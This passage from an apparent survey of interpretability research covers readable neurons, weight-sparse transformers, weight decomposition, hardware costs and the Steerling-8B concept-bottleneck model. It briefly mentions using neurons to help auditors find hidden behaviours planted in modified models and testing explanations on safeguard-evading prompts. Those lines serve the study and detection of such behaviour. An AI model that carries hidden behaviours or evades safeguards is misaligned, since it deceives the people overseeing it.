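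Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

These percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A neuron that responds to similar idioms in two languages could be counted as having one job or two. In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, looking only at strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He says that the score is only a rough guide, and that he included it because early reviewers wanted a number.

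The auditing tool also makes mistakes. It reported unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* neuron because it examined only the text before each activation, but the neuron was often signalling that "boat" was about to come next. Cammarata says the "unrelated jobs" he has checked in depth almost always turn out to be errors of this kind. But if researchers correct only these errors, the score can rise but not fall. A fair audit would also look for unrelated jobs in the neurons that seem to have just one, preferably with judges who don't know which answer the researchers hope for.

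### Measuring what neurons do

Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire published more systematic tests in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides many of its neurons into groups called experts, and a component called the router sends each token to only a few experts.

The researchers first set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero each time the model ran, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its strongest activations, roughly the top 3% and the bottom 3% of its range, so an explanation that covers only those might be enough. Bushnaq's warning about autoencoders, that a small rise in loss can come with a larger drop in ability, applies here too. However, Tigges and colleagues describe the effects on the model's capabilities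 as modest.

Next, the researchers traced how earlier neurons drive each neuron and how later ones use its output, and grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron is mainly about Colorado but has a rare second mode for "tornado". The researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. Using only a neuron's description, a judge model distinguished passages in which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. New text written from these descriptions activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

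Telling a neuron's passages from random text is a fairly easy test. The description "American states" would probably pass it for the Colorado neuron, even though it wrongly includes Utah. In a harder test, which covered only strong activations, the judge predicted the neuron's activity token by token. Tigges and colleagues switched off the neuron, put the predicted activity in its place, and repaired 73% of the damage that a perfect simulation would have repaired. For example, if a perfect simulation would have lowered the loss by 0.010, the predicted activity lowered it by about 0.007.

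### More neurons in larger models

The 92.2% figure comes from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Six were mixture-of-experts models and 17 were dense, meaning that every token passes through all their neurons. The paper measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token, given the same 2.9% rise in loss.

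Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token still rose in every dense family:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
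| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The group also qualifies Goodfire's figure. At each layer, Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or about 7.8%, but they also kept all of a shared expert that processes every token. Counting the shared expert's neurons, they kept about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, it had to keep 12% of them to stay within the same rise in loss.

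Part of the neurons' apparent selectivity may come from the router. In two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens the router sent them. When the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. The group hasn't yet run this check on the model Goodfire tested, whose router depends much less on what the token is.

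The study doesn't test whether the neurons are readable, so its title overstates its results. A model could need 286,000 neurons for a token even if every one had a clear label. The group plans a separate study to check Cammarata's 90% figure.

### What neurons add to the output

Most of this work studies what makes a neuron fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what the neuron then contributes. In a transformer, a neuron multiplies its activation by one fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the running list for that token. The neuron can fire for many reasons, but what it adds varies only in strength and sign.

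Shone and Dunlap translated these lists into words with the J-lens, a technique connected with Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Elie's *J-space, open models* describes the measurement behind it. A researcher slightly changes the numbers at one layer, records how the final layer changes, and averages this over many texts. The average shows which words a neuron's contribution makes more or less likely.

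One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for questions about two seemingly unrelated topics, a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. An automatic description based only on what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers.

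This is useful support for Cammarata because the researchers work outside Goodfire and used a different method. But they also found that changing a few neurons seldom makes a model answer a factual question wrongly. Most of the neurons behind a fact represent something related to it, so a scientist can recognise each contribution but still has to work out how they combine.

A companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested whether neurons could be used to detect harmful text. They generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models.

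### Readable parts and an understood whole

Several researchers thought Cammarata had claimed too much. *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports three objections from October, before the follow-up studies appeared. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the study of modular addition, found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) adds that Nanda thinks the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely.

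Cammarata replied that some people had taken the claims too far and that the essay doesn't offer a full solution. He also accepted that nobody knows how much combinations of neurons matter. "Hunch" is too harsh a word for the claim about single neurons, given the November experiments, but those experiments don't resolve Hilton's objection.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons that have a recognisable function. ARC wants to deduce a whole network's accuracy from its weights, and has only partly explained even its own 16-neuron network, which finds the second-largest number in a list. Someone could label all 16 neurons and still not know how the network does this.

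The number of parts is a further obstacle. At one second per neuron, a person would need more than three days to look at the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model uses for a single token. The model that predicts hospital readmissions had the same problem with its 4,000 readable terms, but a doctor could add those up, whereas the effect of each neuron in a language model depends on how later neurons process its output.

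Readable neurons can still be a good starting point, as they were for the modular addition network, where the neurons' formulas turned out to be pieces of a single calculation. Nobody has found such a compact explanation for a whole language model, which may instead contain many separate mechanisms that each need explaining. AI agents can now do much of that work, but people would still have to understand the explanations.

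In the forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people want explanations mostly for unexpected behaviour, so it matters which texts Goodfire used. A description might work well on ordinary text but fail on gibberish, on prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, or on a pattern that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. testingthewaters suggests testing whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Passing this test on unfamiliar prompts would come much closer to meeting de Regt's criterion of intelligibility than predicting when one neuron will fire would.

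For InceptionV1, the evidence favours the view that opacity results from current methods. If Cammarata's judgements hold up, ordinary improvements in design made nearly every neuron in the last layer readable, without a different dataset or a larger network. Some of the apparent disorder came from the images researchers used to inspect the network, not from the network itself. Engineers had adopted the design changes for other reasons, so making the neurons readable didn't require giving up performance. Large language models are a harder case. Better tools may show that their neurons are readable too, but only training could reduce the number of neurons that take part in each prediction.

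## Weight-sparse transformers: training for small circuits

In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make language models easier to understand by changing the training method. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they held most of a model's weights at exactly zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. Such a network has little room for superposition.

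### Keeping most weights at zero

The models are small transformers trained to predict Python code. Training starts with a dense network, in which nearly all the weights are nonzero. After each step of gradient descent, the program keeps the weights that are largest in magnitude in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps progressively fewer over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 is left in the sparsest models.

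Suppose the program can keep two of four weights, and they are currently 0.90, −0.04, 0 and 0. The next training step changes them to 0.88, −0.02, 0.03 and 0.01. The program keeps 0.88 and 0.03 and sets the other two to zero. A removed connection can therefore return, but only if a single step makes its weight larger in magnitude than one of the weights the program had kept.

Gao and colleagues also gave the model a dense table of which token tends to follow which. People can read this table directly, and because of it the few remaining weights don't need to store common pairs.

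### Isolating a circuit by pruning

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the model chooses whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could perform it, a procedure called pruning.

Pruning leaves the weights alone and learns an on-off switch for every node. A node is a neuron, a channel in an attention layer, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to a token's running list of numbers. A node that is switched off outputs its average over the training data, whatever the input, so it carries no information about the case at hand. The search minimises

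task loss + *k* × number of nodes left on

where *k* sets how much each extra node counts against the circuit. The standard target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. Gao and colleagues then measured a circuit's size by its edges, the nonzero weights that connect its nodes.

A circuit is sufficient if it still does the task when every node outside it is switched off. Pruning selects for sufficiency, so sufficiency is weak evidence that the full model works the same way. The researchers also tested whether the circuits were necessary by switching off only the nodes in them, and the model became much worse at the tasks.

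### How the model closes a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It relies on an attention layer, in which every token has a key and a value. The current token also has a query, and the product of that query and another token's key determines how much of the other token's value the layer copies.

In Python code, a string often comes right after an opening parenthesis. In the model's first layer of neurons, one neuron's output is positive for either kind of opening quotation mark, while another's is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention layer uses the first neuron's output as the key and the second's as the value, with a query that hardly varies.

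In an example with invented figures, the query is 1, and the key is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at each of ten other tokens. Attention is proportional to *e* raised to the product of query and key, so the opening mark gets 148 / (148 + 10), or 94%, of the attention. If its value is +2 for a double mark and −2 for a single mark, and the other tokens' values are zero, the layer adds about +1.9 or −1.9 to the current token's list. The output layer uses the sign to predict the matching mark.

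A second circuit determines whether a list of numbers in Python needs one closing bracket or two. One part of it averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and another part applies a threshold. For example, two open brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2 and one averages 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 would separate them. But two open brackets among 40 tokens average only 0.05, which is below that threshold. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a long nested list would make the model close only one bracket. The full model made this mistake when they tested it, and so did dense models of similar ability.

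De Regt's criterion of intelligibility requires this ability to predict behaviour in outline. However, Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each. The main channels in the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could have traced the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

### Sixteen times smaller, at a price

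The researchers compared a sparsely trained model with an ordinary dense model that predicted Python code about equally well. When they pruned both models for each task, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller.

At a fixed total size, making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Gao and colleagues found that making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same can give both smaller circuits and better predictions. For example, a matrix that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 neurons with 10,000 nonzero weights has an average of 10 per neuron. If it connects 4,000 inputs to 4,000 neurons, the same 10,000 weights average 2.5 per neuron, and there are 16 times as many positions where training can place them.

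The researchers could not scale weight-sparse transformers beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed this as a challenge in November 2026. Training for longer improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. In the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls this a "terrible cost" but considers it worth accepting because the circuits are so clean.

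### Whether pruning finds the model's own circuits

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, but pruning could find circuits that the full model doesn't use.

One test used a task that no sensible language model performs, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the target word a probability of more than 95%. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes.

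Another task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori pruned using only sentences with one male and one female name. A circuit can get these right by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model can't have relied on the second rule, because it did fairly well on sentences with two male or two female names, giving the right pronoun an average probability of 81%. Many of the pruned circuits did rely on that rule, and they failed almost completely when both names had the same gender.

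Drori set the switched-off nodes to zero instead of to their averages, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. The necessity test and the successful prediction about long lists are stronger evidence than small size alone. But Gao and colleagues, who reported both, acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test, which replaces a supposedly irrelevant node's output with its output on different text.

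Comparing circuits is difficult too. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained dense and sparse models to predict steps in simple logical proofs. The two kinds seemed to share many of their most important attention heads, but much of this agreement disappeared when the researchers broke ties between equally scored heads at random instead of by a fixed rule.

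### Explaining one weight at a time

Researchers can also avoid choosing a convenient task by studying what a single weight does across all kinds of text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at what those places had in common. For one weight, the function returned true at the words "import" and "from".

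To test a function, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the function was true:

recovery = 1 − (remaining rise in loss / rise in loss with the weight removed everywhere)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it only where the function is true leaves a rise of 0.0002. The recovery is 80%. The researchers also restored the weight only where the function was false, which should recover very little. They counted a weight as interpretable if recovery was at least 75% in the first case and at most 25% in the second. The function also had to be false at least half the time, because a function that was always true would give 100% recovery without explaining anything.

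| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. Without the dense controls, the first column would be misleading, because even in Pythia about one weight in eight seemed to have an explanation. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same design and training text. The sparse model's rate is about six times as high as the dense model's. Part of this difference may come from measurement, since single weights in dense models seldom have much effect on their own and their scores therefore depend more on chance.

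Even in OpenAI's model, 85% of the sampled nonzero weights failed the strictest test. Some of these weights may have explanations that the functions couldn't express, because the functions mostly used one to three neighbouring tokens and couldn't detect, for example, that a phrase refers to a person. Even a function that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the calculation.

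### Bridges to a dense model

Since sparse models need so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried to use one to explain an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, which translate between the two models' internal numbers before every attention layer and every layer of neurons. Training rewarded accurate translation in both directions. It also rewarded matching the dense model's predictions when a calculation began in one model and finished in the other.

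They tested the bridges on a dense model with four layers. In the sparse model, they changed the channel that records the type of quotation mark from "double" to "single", and used a bridge to make the matching change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to predict a single mark. A similar change to a channel for lines beginning with "while" made a colon more likely at the end of a line, but the effect was weaker.

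These two results suggest that some channels in the sparse model have counterparts in the dense one. But the researchers picked both channels by hand, and changing one quantity doesn't show that the rest of the calculation matches. They call the work preliminary. To save computation, they suggest training bridged models only on narrow but important kinds of text, such as those involving deception.

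### Splitting a dense model into sparse parts

Others have skipped the sparse model and decomposed the dense one's weights directly. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replaced each weight matrix *W* with a product of two matrices that are mostly zeros:

*W* ≈ *A* × *B*

This puts a row of intermediate units between the inputs and outputs. A unit that reads from 3 inputs and writes to 4 outputs affects 12 entries of the original matrix but has only 7 connections to inspect.

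Yan and colleagues decomposed all 48 attention and neuron matrices in GPT-2 Small this way. After they adjusted the remaining weights, the model's loss was 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model with the same number of nonzero weights that they trained to be sparse from the start. Decomposition used 20.6 million tokens of text, and sparse training used 2.9 billion. The decomposed model's circuits passed tests of sufficiency and necessity on all four tasks. On two of those tasks, removing the sparse-trained model's circuits barely reduced its performance.

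The token count excludes the text originally used to train GPT-2, so the saving comes from reusing the results of the original dense training. About a third of the weights were still nonzero, far more than in OpenAI's sparsest models. In a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, Yan and colleagues replaced only one matrix.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weights of a dense model with 67 million parameters into a sum of simple pieces, only a few of which should matter for any input. The method addresses the weakness Drori found in pruning by training against an adversary, which searches for the combination of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal does most damage. The decomposition must still preserve the model's output, so pieces whose effects merely cancel out would fail. The researchers understood some of the pieces well enough to edit by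 hand how the model predicts emotions. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) applies the method to models with up to 8 billion parameters, but Yan and colleagues could not get the method's original version to reproduce even one GPT-2 matrix as accurately as rival methods did.

Dense models may need less untangling than Gao and colleagues assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary neurons give descriptions as sparse as those of sparse autoencoders. This fits Cammarata's view of neurons.

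### How much of the cost comes from the chips

The zeros in a sparse model save little time on current chips because the chips mostly carry out the multiplications by zero anyway. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second in its tensor cores, which multiply dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in its other circuits. Scattered nonzero weights don't form dense blocks, so a program that skips the zeros usually has to use the slower circuits.

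Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that ideas in computing often win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better. For example, most of the methods needed for deep neural networks existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to them, and deep networks succeeded only after researchers began using graphics chips designed for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same job with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

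The argument is strongest for running a finished sparse model. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, skipping the zeros removes 99.9% of the multiplications. The H100's slower circuits run at about a sixteenth of the speed of its tensor cores, so in theory they could finish about 60 times sooner by skipping the zeros. On the same assumptions, skipping zeros should be faster whenever fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that it was faster only below 1%, because fetching scattered numbers from memory also takes time.

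They also argue that no chip could make sparse multiplication as efficient as dense, since a sparse chip needs extra wiring to send each weight to the right place. This wiring limits how many multiplications the chip can do per second, but a sparse model needs far fewer of them. A chip built for sparsity might therefore remove much of the penalty for running a sparse model.

Each training step requires three large matrix multiplications: one to make the prediction, one to pass the error back through the layers, and one to work out how every weight should change. The first two involve the sparse weights and could skip the zeros. The third has to cover all the weights, including those at zero, to determine which of them should become nonzero again. If the three take equal time, a perfect sparse chip would reduce the total by at most a factor of three. A 100-fold penalty would fall to about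 33-fold, and a 1,000-fold penalty to about 333-fold.

So most of the training penalty comes from the current method for finding the nonzero weights. That method also starts with a dense network and leaves many neurons permanently inactive. Gao and colleagues suggest that a better method might check the missing connections only occasionally. This would still support the claim that the penalty results from current practice, but engineers would have to invent the method as well as the chip.

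Better chips could not restore the accuracy a model loses when it has fewer nonzero weights at a given size, or stop circuits from growing as training continues. People would still spend days interpreting each circuit.

Hooker expected new chips or software to correct the bias against scattered zeros within a few generations. Progress has been slow:

- Nvidia's tensor cores can double their speed only if two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Shao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *SlideSparse*, report that forcing this pattern on a Qwen3 model cut its accuracy on reasoning problems from 54% to 15%.
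- New software for Nvidia chips, described in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), takes advantage of irregular zeros but speeds up training by at most 21.9%.
- Cerebras makes a chip with built-in support for irregular zeros in training, according to *Enabling High-Sparsity Foundational Llama Models with Efficient Pretraining and Deployment* (2024). But *Exploring Sparse Matrix Multiplication Kernels on the Cerebras CS-3* (2026) notes that the company's standard programming interface still stores all the zeros, which limits the size of the matrices.

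Hooker admits that it is hard to know how an idea would have performed on different hardware. Training the same sparse model on Cerebras and Nvidia chips, and comparing the cost of each run with that of an equally good dense model, would test this directly.

A milder kind of sparsity may also be more efficient. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes language models that limit how many neurons are active at once, without requiring most weights to be zero. Their neurons were easy to interpret, and moderately wider layers made up for the lost accuracy.

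### Harder tasks and larger models

All 20 of OpenAI's tasks have short solutions that a programmer could write, as modular addition does. Small circuits for such tasks show that training can find an understandable solution where one exists. Ordinary training failed to do this for ARC's 432-parameter network. The circuits are much weaker evidence about problems like protein folding, for which nobody knows a short solution.

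Gao and colleagues hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Even on optimistic assumptions, they expect the circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large, so people would need AI systems to help interpret them. They also accept that more capable models may do some tasks in ways that have no simple description. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) adds that much of the computation in the existing small models remains unexplained.

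Training a sparse model on protein sequences or medical scans would test the approach on problems where opacity matters more to scientists. Researchers would then have to find circuits without knowing what rule to look for.

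## Steerling-8B: a language model trained to predict through named concepts

To explain a sparse model, researchers have to work out after training what its parts do. With a concept bottleneck, people decide beforehand what some of the parts should mean. In the version that Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, one network predicts a list of named concepts from the input, and a second function predicts the answer from the concepts alone:

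*c* = φ(*x*)

*y* = ψ(*c*)

Suppose *x* is an X-ray of a knee, *c* holds scores for bone spurs and for narrowing of the joint, and *y* is the severity of arthritis. If ψ is a weighted sum, it might be 0.5 × spurs + 0.8 × narrowing (invented weights). A knee that scores 1 for spurs and 2 for narrowing gets a severity of 2.1. A doctor who sees that the supposed spur is only a shadow can change the spur score to zero, and the severity falls to 1.6. But she can't see how φ turned pixels into a score for spurs, because φ is usually an ordinary deep network.

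A strict bottleneck often loses accuracy because the chosen concepts leave out information the task needs (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*). Later designs added a side channel for that information, which makes the model more accurate but lets part of the prediction bypass the named concepts.

Guide Labs applied the side-channel design to a language model with 8 billion parameters and released the weights in February 2026. The company says in its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), that users can trace whatever the model writes to the prompt, understandable concepts and the training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains how the company built and tested the model.

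### A library of 33,732 concepts

A model that reads knee X-rays may need only a few concepts, but a language model needs enough to cover whatever people write about. To produce these concepts, Madsen and colleagues split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had another language model, Mistral-Small, tag each passage with its topics, purpose and tone. This gave about 14 million different tags. Software grouped similar tags, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", into 80,000 clusters. The researchers discarded about 17,000 clusters that Mistral-Small scored as incoherent, had the model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates.

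The resulting library has 33,732 concepts, a few of which describe tone or other features besides subject matter. A smaller model learned from the tagged passages and then labelled all 11 billion passages in the training text.

Nobody could check that many names by hand, so the researchers ran a small study. They showed people only the words that were unusually common in passages with a given concept. People judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and that they were incoherent in 17%. The rest were borderline. In a second round, people rated how well various names fitted the words, without knowing where each name came from. Mistral-Small's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by people averaged 3.50, and the names of similar but wrong concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

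Mistral-Small therefore seems to name clusters at least as well as people do. But the second round covered only 34 concepts, about one in a thousand, and didn't test whether the labels were on the right passages. When Mistral-Small scored the smaller model's labels on new passages, the average score was 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means the concept is moderately present.

### How a word's score splits into contributions

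Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It starts with a block of 64 masked tokens and fills them in gradually, in any order, whereas most language models write one token at a time from left to right. Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because it helps to measure how much each word of the prompt matters. Researchers usually measure this by removing a word and checking what changes. An ordinary language model may react strangely to the gap because its training text had none, but Steerling-8B was trained throughout on text with masked words.

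For every masked token, the transformer produces a list of 4,096 numbers, *h*. An ordinary language model would compare *h* directly with a list of numbers for each possible word and get a score for that word. Steerling-8B first splits *h* into three parts:

*h* = known part + unknown part + residual

The known part comes from the 33,732 named concepts. Each has its own list of numbers, called its vector, and a small network computes how active the concept is, from 0 to 1. The model multiplies each vector by this activation and adds up the results. The unknown part works the same way, but uses 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learns for itself. The residual is *h* minus the other two parts. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to each token.

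In a toy version where each list has only two numbers, the model has to complete "The chef added more". Three concepts are active: cooking, chemistry and one without a name. The list for "salt" is (2, 1), and the list for "pepper" is (2, −1). To get a concept's contribution to a word's score, the model multiplies the matching numbers in their two lists and adds the results.

| Part | Activation × vector | Result | "Salt" | "Pepper" |
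|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0.9 × (2, 0) | (1.8, 0) | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Chemistry | 0.2 × (1, 1) | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Unnamed concept | 0.5 × (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Residual | none | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0 |
| Total | | (2.1, 0.9) | 5.1 | 3.3 |

The contributions add up exactly to the score the model would get from *h* directly. They can also be used to predict the effect of an edit. The score for "salt" is 1.8 higher than the score for "pepper", which makes "salt" about six times (*e*^1.8) as likely. Removing the chemistry contribution would shrink the gap to 1.4 and make "salt" only about four times as likely.

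A list of the largest contributions can still be misleading. Cooking accounts for most of the score of "salt", but it adds just as much to "pepper", so it can't explain the 1.8-point gap between them. The unnamed concept provides 1.0 point of that gap, and chemistry and the residual provide 0.4 each. To find out why the model predicted a word, a user has to compare the contributions to that word's score with the contributions to the closest alternative's.

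### Training the concept layer

Nothing in the formula forces the concept called "cooking" to have anything to do with cooking. Madsen and colleagues therefore trained the transformer and the concept layer together on the sum of four losses, each with the same weight:

loss = word loss + concept loss + reconstruction loss + independence loss

The word loss measures how well the model fills in the masked tokens. The concept loss compares the activations with the labels. Since a label covers a whole passage and doesn't say which word expresses the concept, the program first calculates the probability that the concept appears at least once. If "cooking" has activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three masked tokens, that probability is

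1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.64

The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce what is left of *h* after subtracting the concepts on the label, so that little remains for the residual. The independence loss penalises correlations between the known and unknown parts. Without it, an unnamed concept could duplicate "cooking", and the contribution listed for "cooking" would be too small.

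The named activations are unreliable early in training, so the program at first used the correct labels in their place, then gradually switched to the model's own predictions. It also dropped the residual at random to reduce the model's dependence on it.

### Testing the cost at different scales

To measure what the concept layer costs, Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of language model, the usual left-to-right kind and their diffusion kind, each with and without concepts. The models had between about 10 million and 5 billion parameters, not counting the concept layer. For each of several computing budgets, the researchers estimated which size of model would give the lowest loss, and then fitted the formula

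lowest loss = *a* × *C*^(−*α*)

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations in training. A larger *α* means that the loss falls faster as computing grows.

| Kind of model | *α* without concepts | *α* with concepts | Fall in loss from ten times the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 0.060 | 0.070 | 13% without, 15% with |
| Diffusion | 0.053 | 0.072 | 11% without, 15% with |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the concept layer adds a "small, fixed" offset and no penalty that grows with scale. They express the offset as a change in exponents, 0.010 for one kind of model and 0.019 for the other, and don't convert it into extra loss or computing. But a constant change in an exponent produces a performance gap that varies with the amount of computing. Taken literally, these exponents mean that the models with concepts catch up as computing grows.

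The researchers warn against reading the exponents that way. The library is the same size for every model, so the concept layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest one and about 4% in Steerling-8B. The smallest models with concepts did unusually badly for their size, which makes the improvement with size look faster than it was.

The comparison also covers a narrower range than the "three orders of magnitude" that the researchers cite. Training used 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations for the models without concepts and 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰ for those with them, so the two ranges overlap by a factor of only ten. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, which extends the range well past a factor of 1,000, but Guide Labs trained no matching model without concepts. Steerling-8B's loss was 2.72, compared with the 2.61 predicted from the small models, which means the average probability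 it gave to the correct token was about 10% lower than expected.

The researchers also tracked four measures of interpretability, and in the small models all four improved with more computing. The table compares the values they predicted for Steerling-8B with the actual values, before and after further training to follow instructions.

| Measure | Better if | Predicted | Base model | Instruction-trained model |
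|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | lower | 2.16 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Share of the score from concepts | higher | 0.915 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Match between a concept's name and the words it promotes (1 to 5) | higher | 3.87 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The concept loss sounds better than it is because it averages over 33,732 concepts, almost all of which are absent from any one passage. If a typical passage had ten concepts (an invented figure), a model that gave every concept the same small probability would already score about 0.0027. Guide Labs also reports a more useful figure, an AUC of 0.962 for detecting named concepts in new text, but the correct answers in that test presumably came from the same automatic labelling.

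Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. Steerling-8B was about a tenth below their mean of 57.8%. It beat Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, but on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 46% while the other four scored between 64% and 66%. The gap widened after instruction training, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks and the five comparison models averaged 45.4%.

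Part of this gap comes from the training method and text rather than from the concepts. Late in the main training run, the program masked so many words that the model's MMLU score fell. The training text also contained little mathematics or code. A further 150 billion tokens of training, with less masking and a better mix of text, raised the score from 30% to 46%. Comparing Steerling-8B with an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same text with the same amount of computing would show how much of the remaining gap comes from the concept layer.

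### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that building human knowledge into AI systems helps at first but eventually limits their progress. In chess, programs that searched far more positions beat those based on human ideas about the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods that learned from data outperformed methods based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in general methods of search and learning, which keep improving as computers get faster, rather than what people have already discovered.

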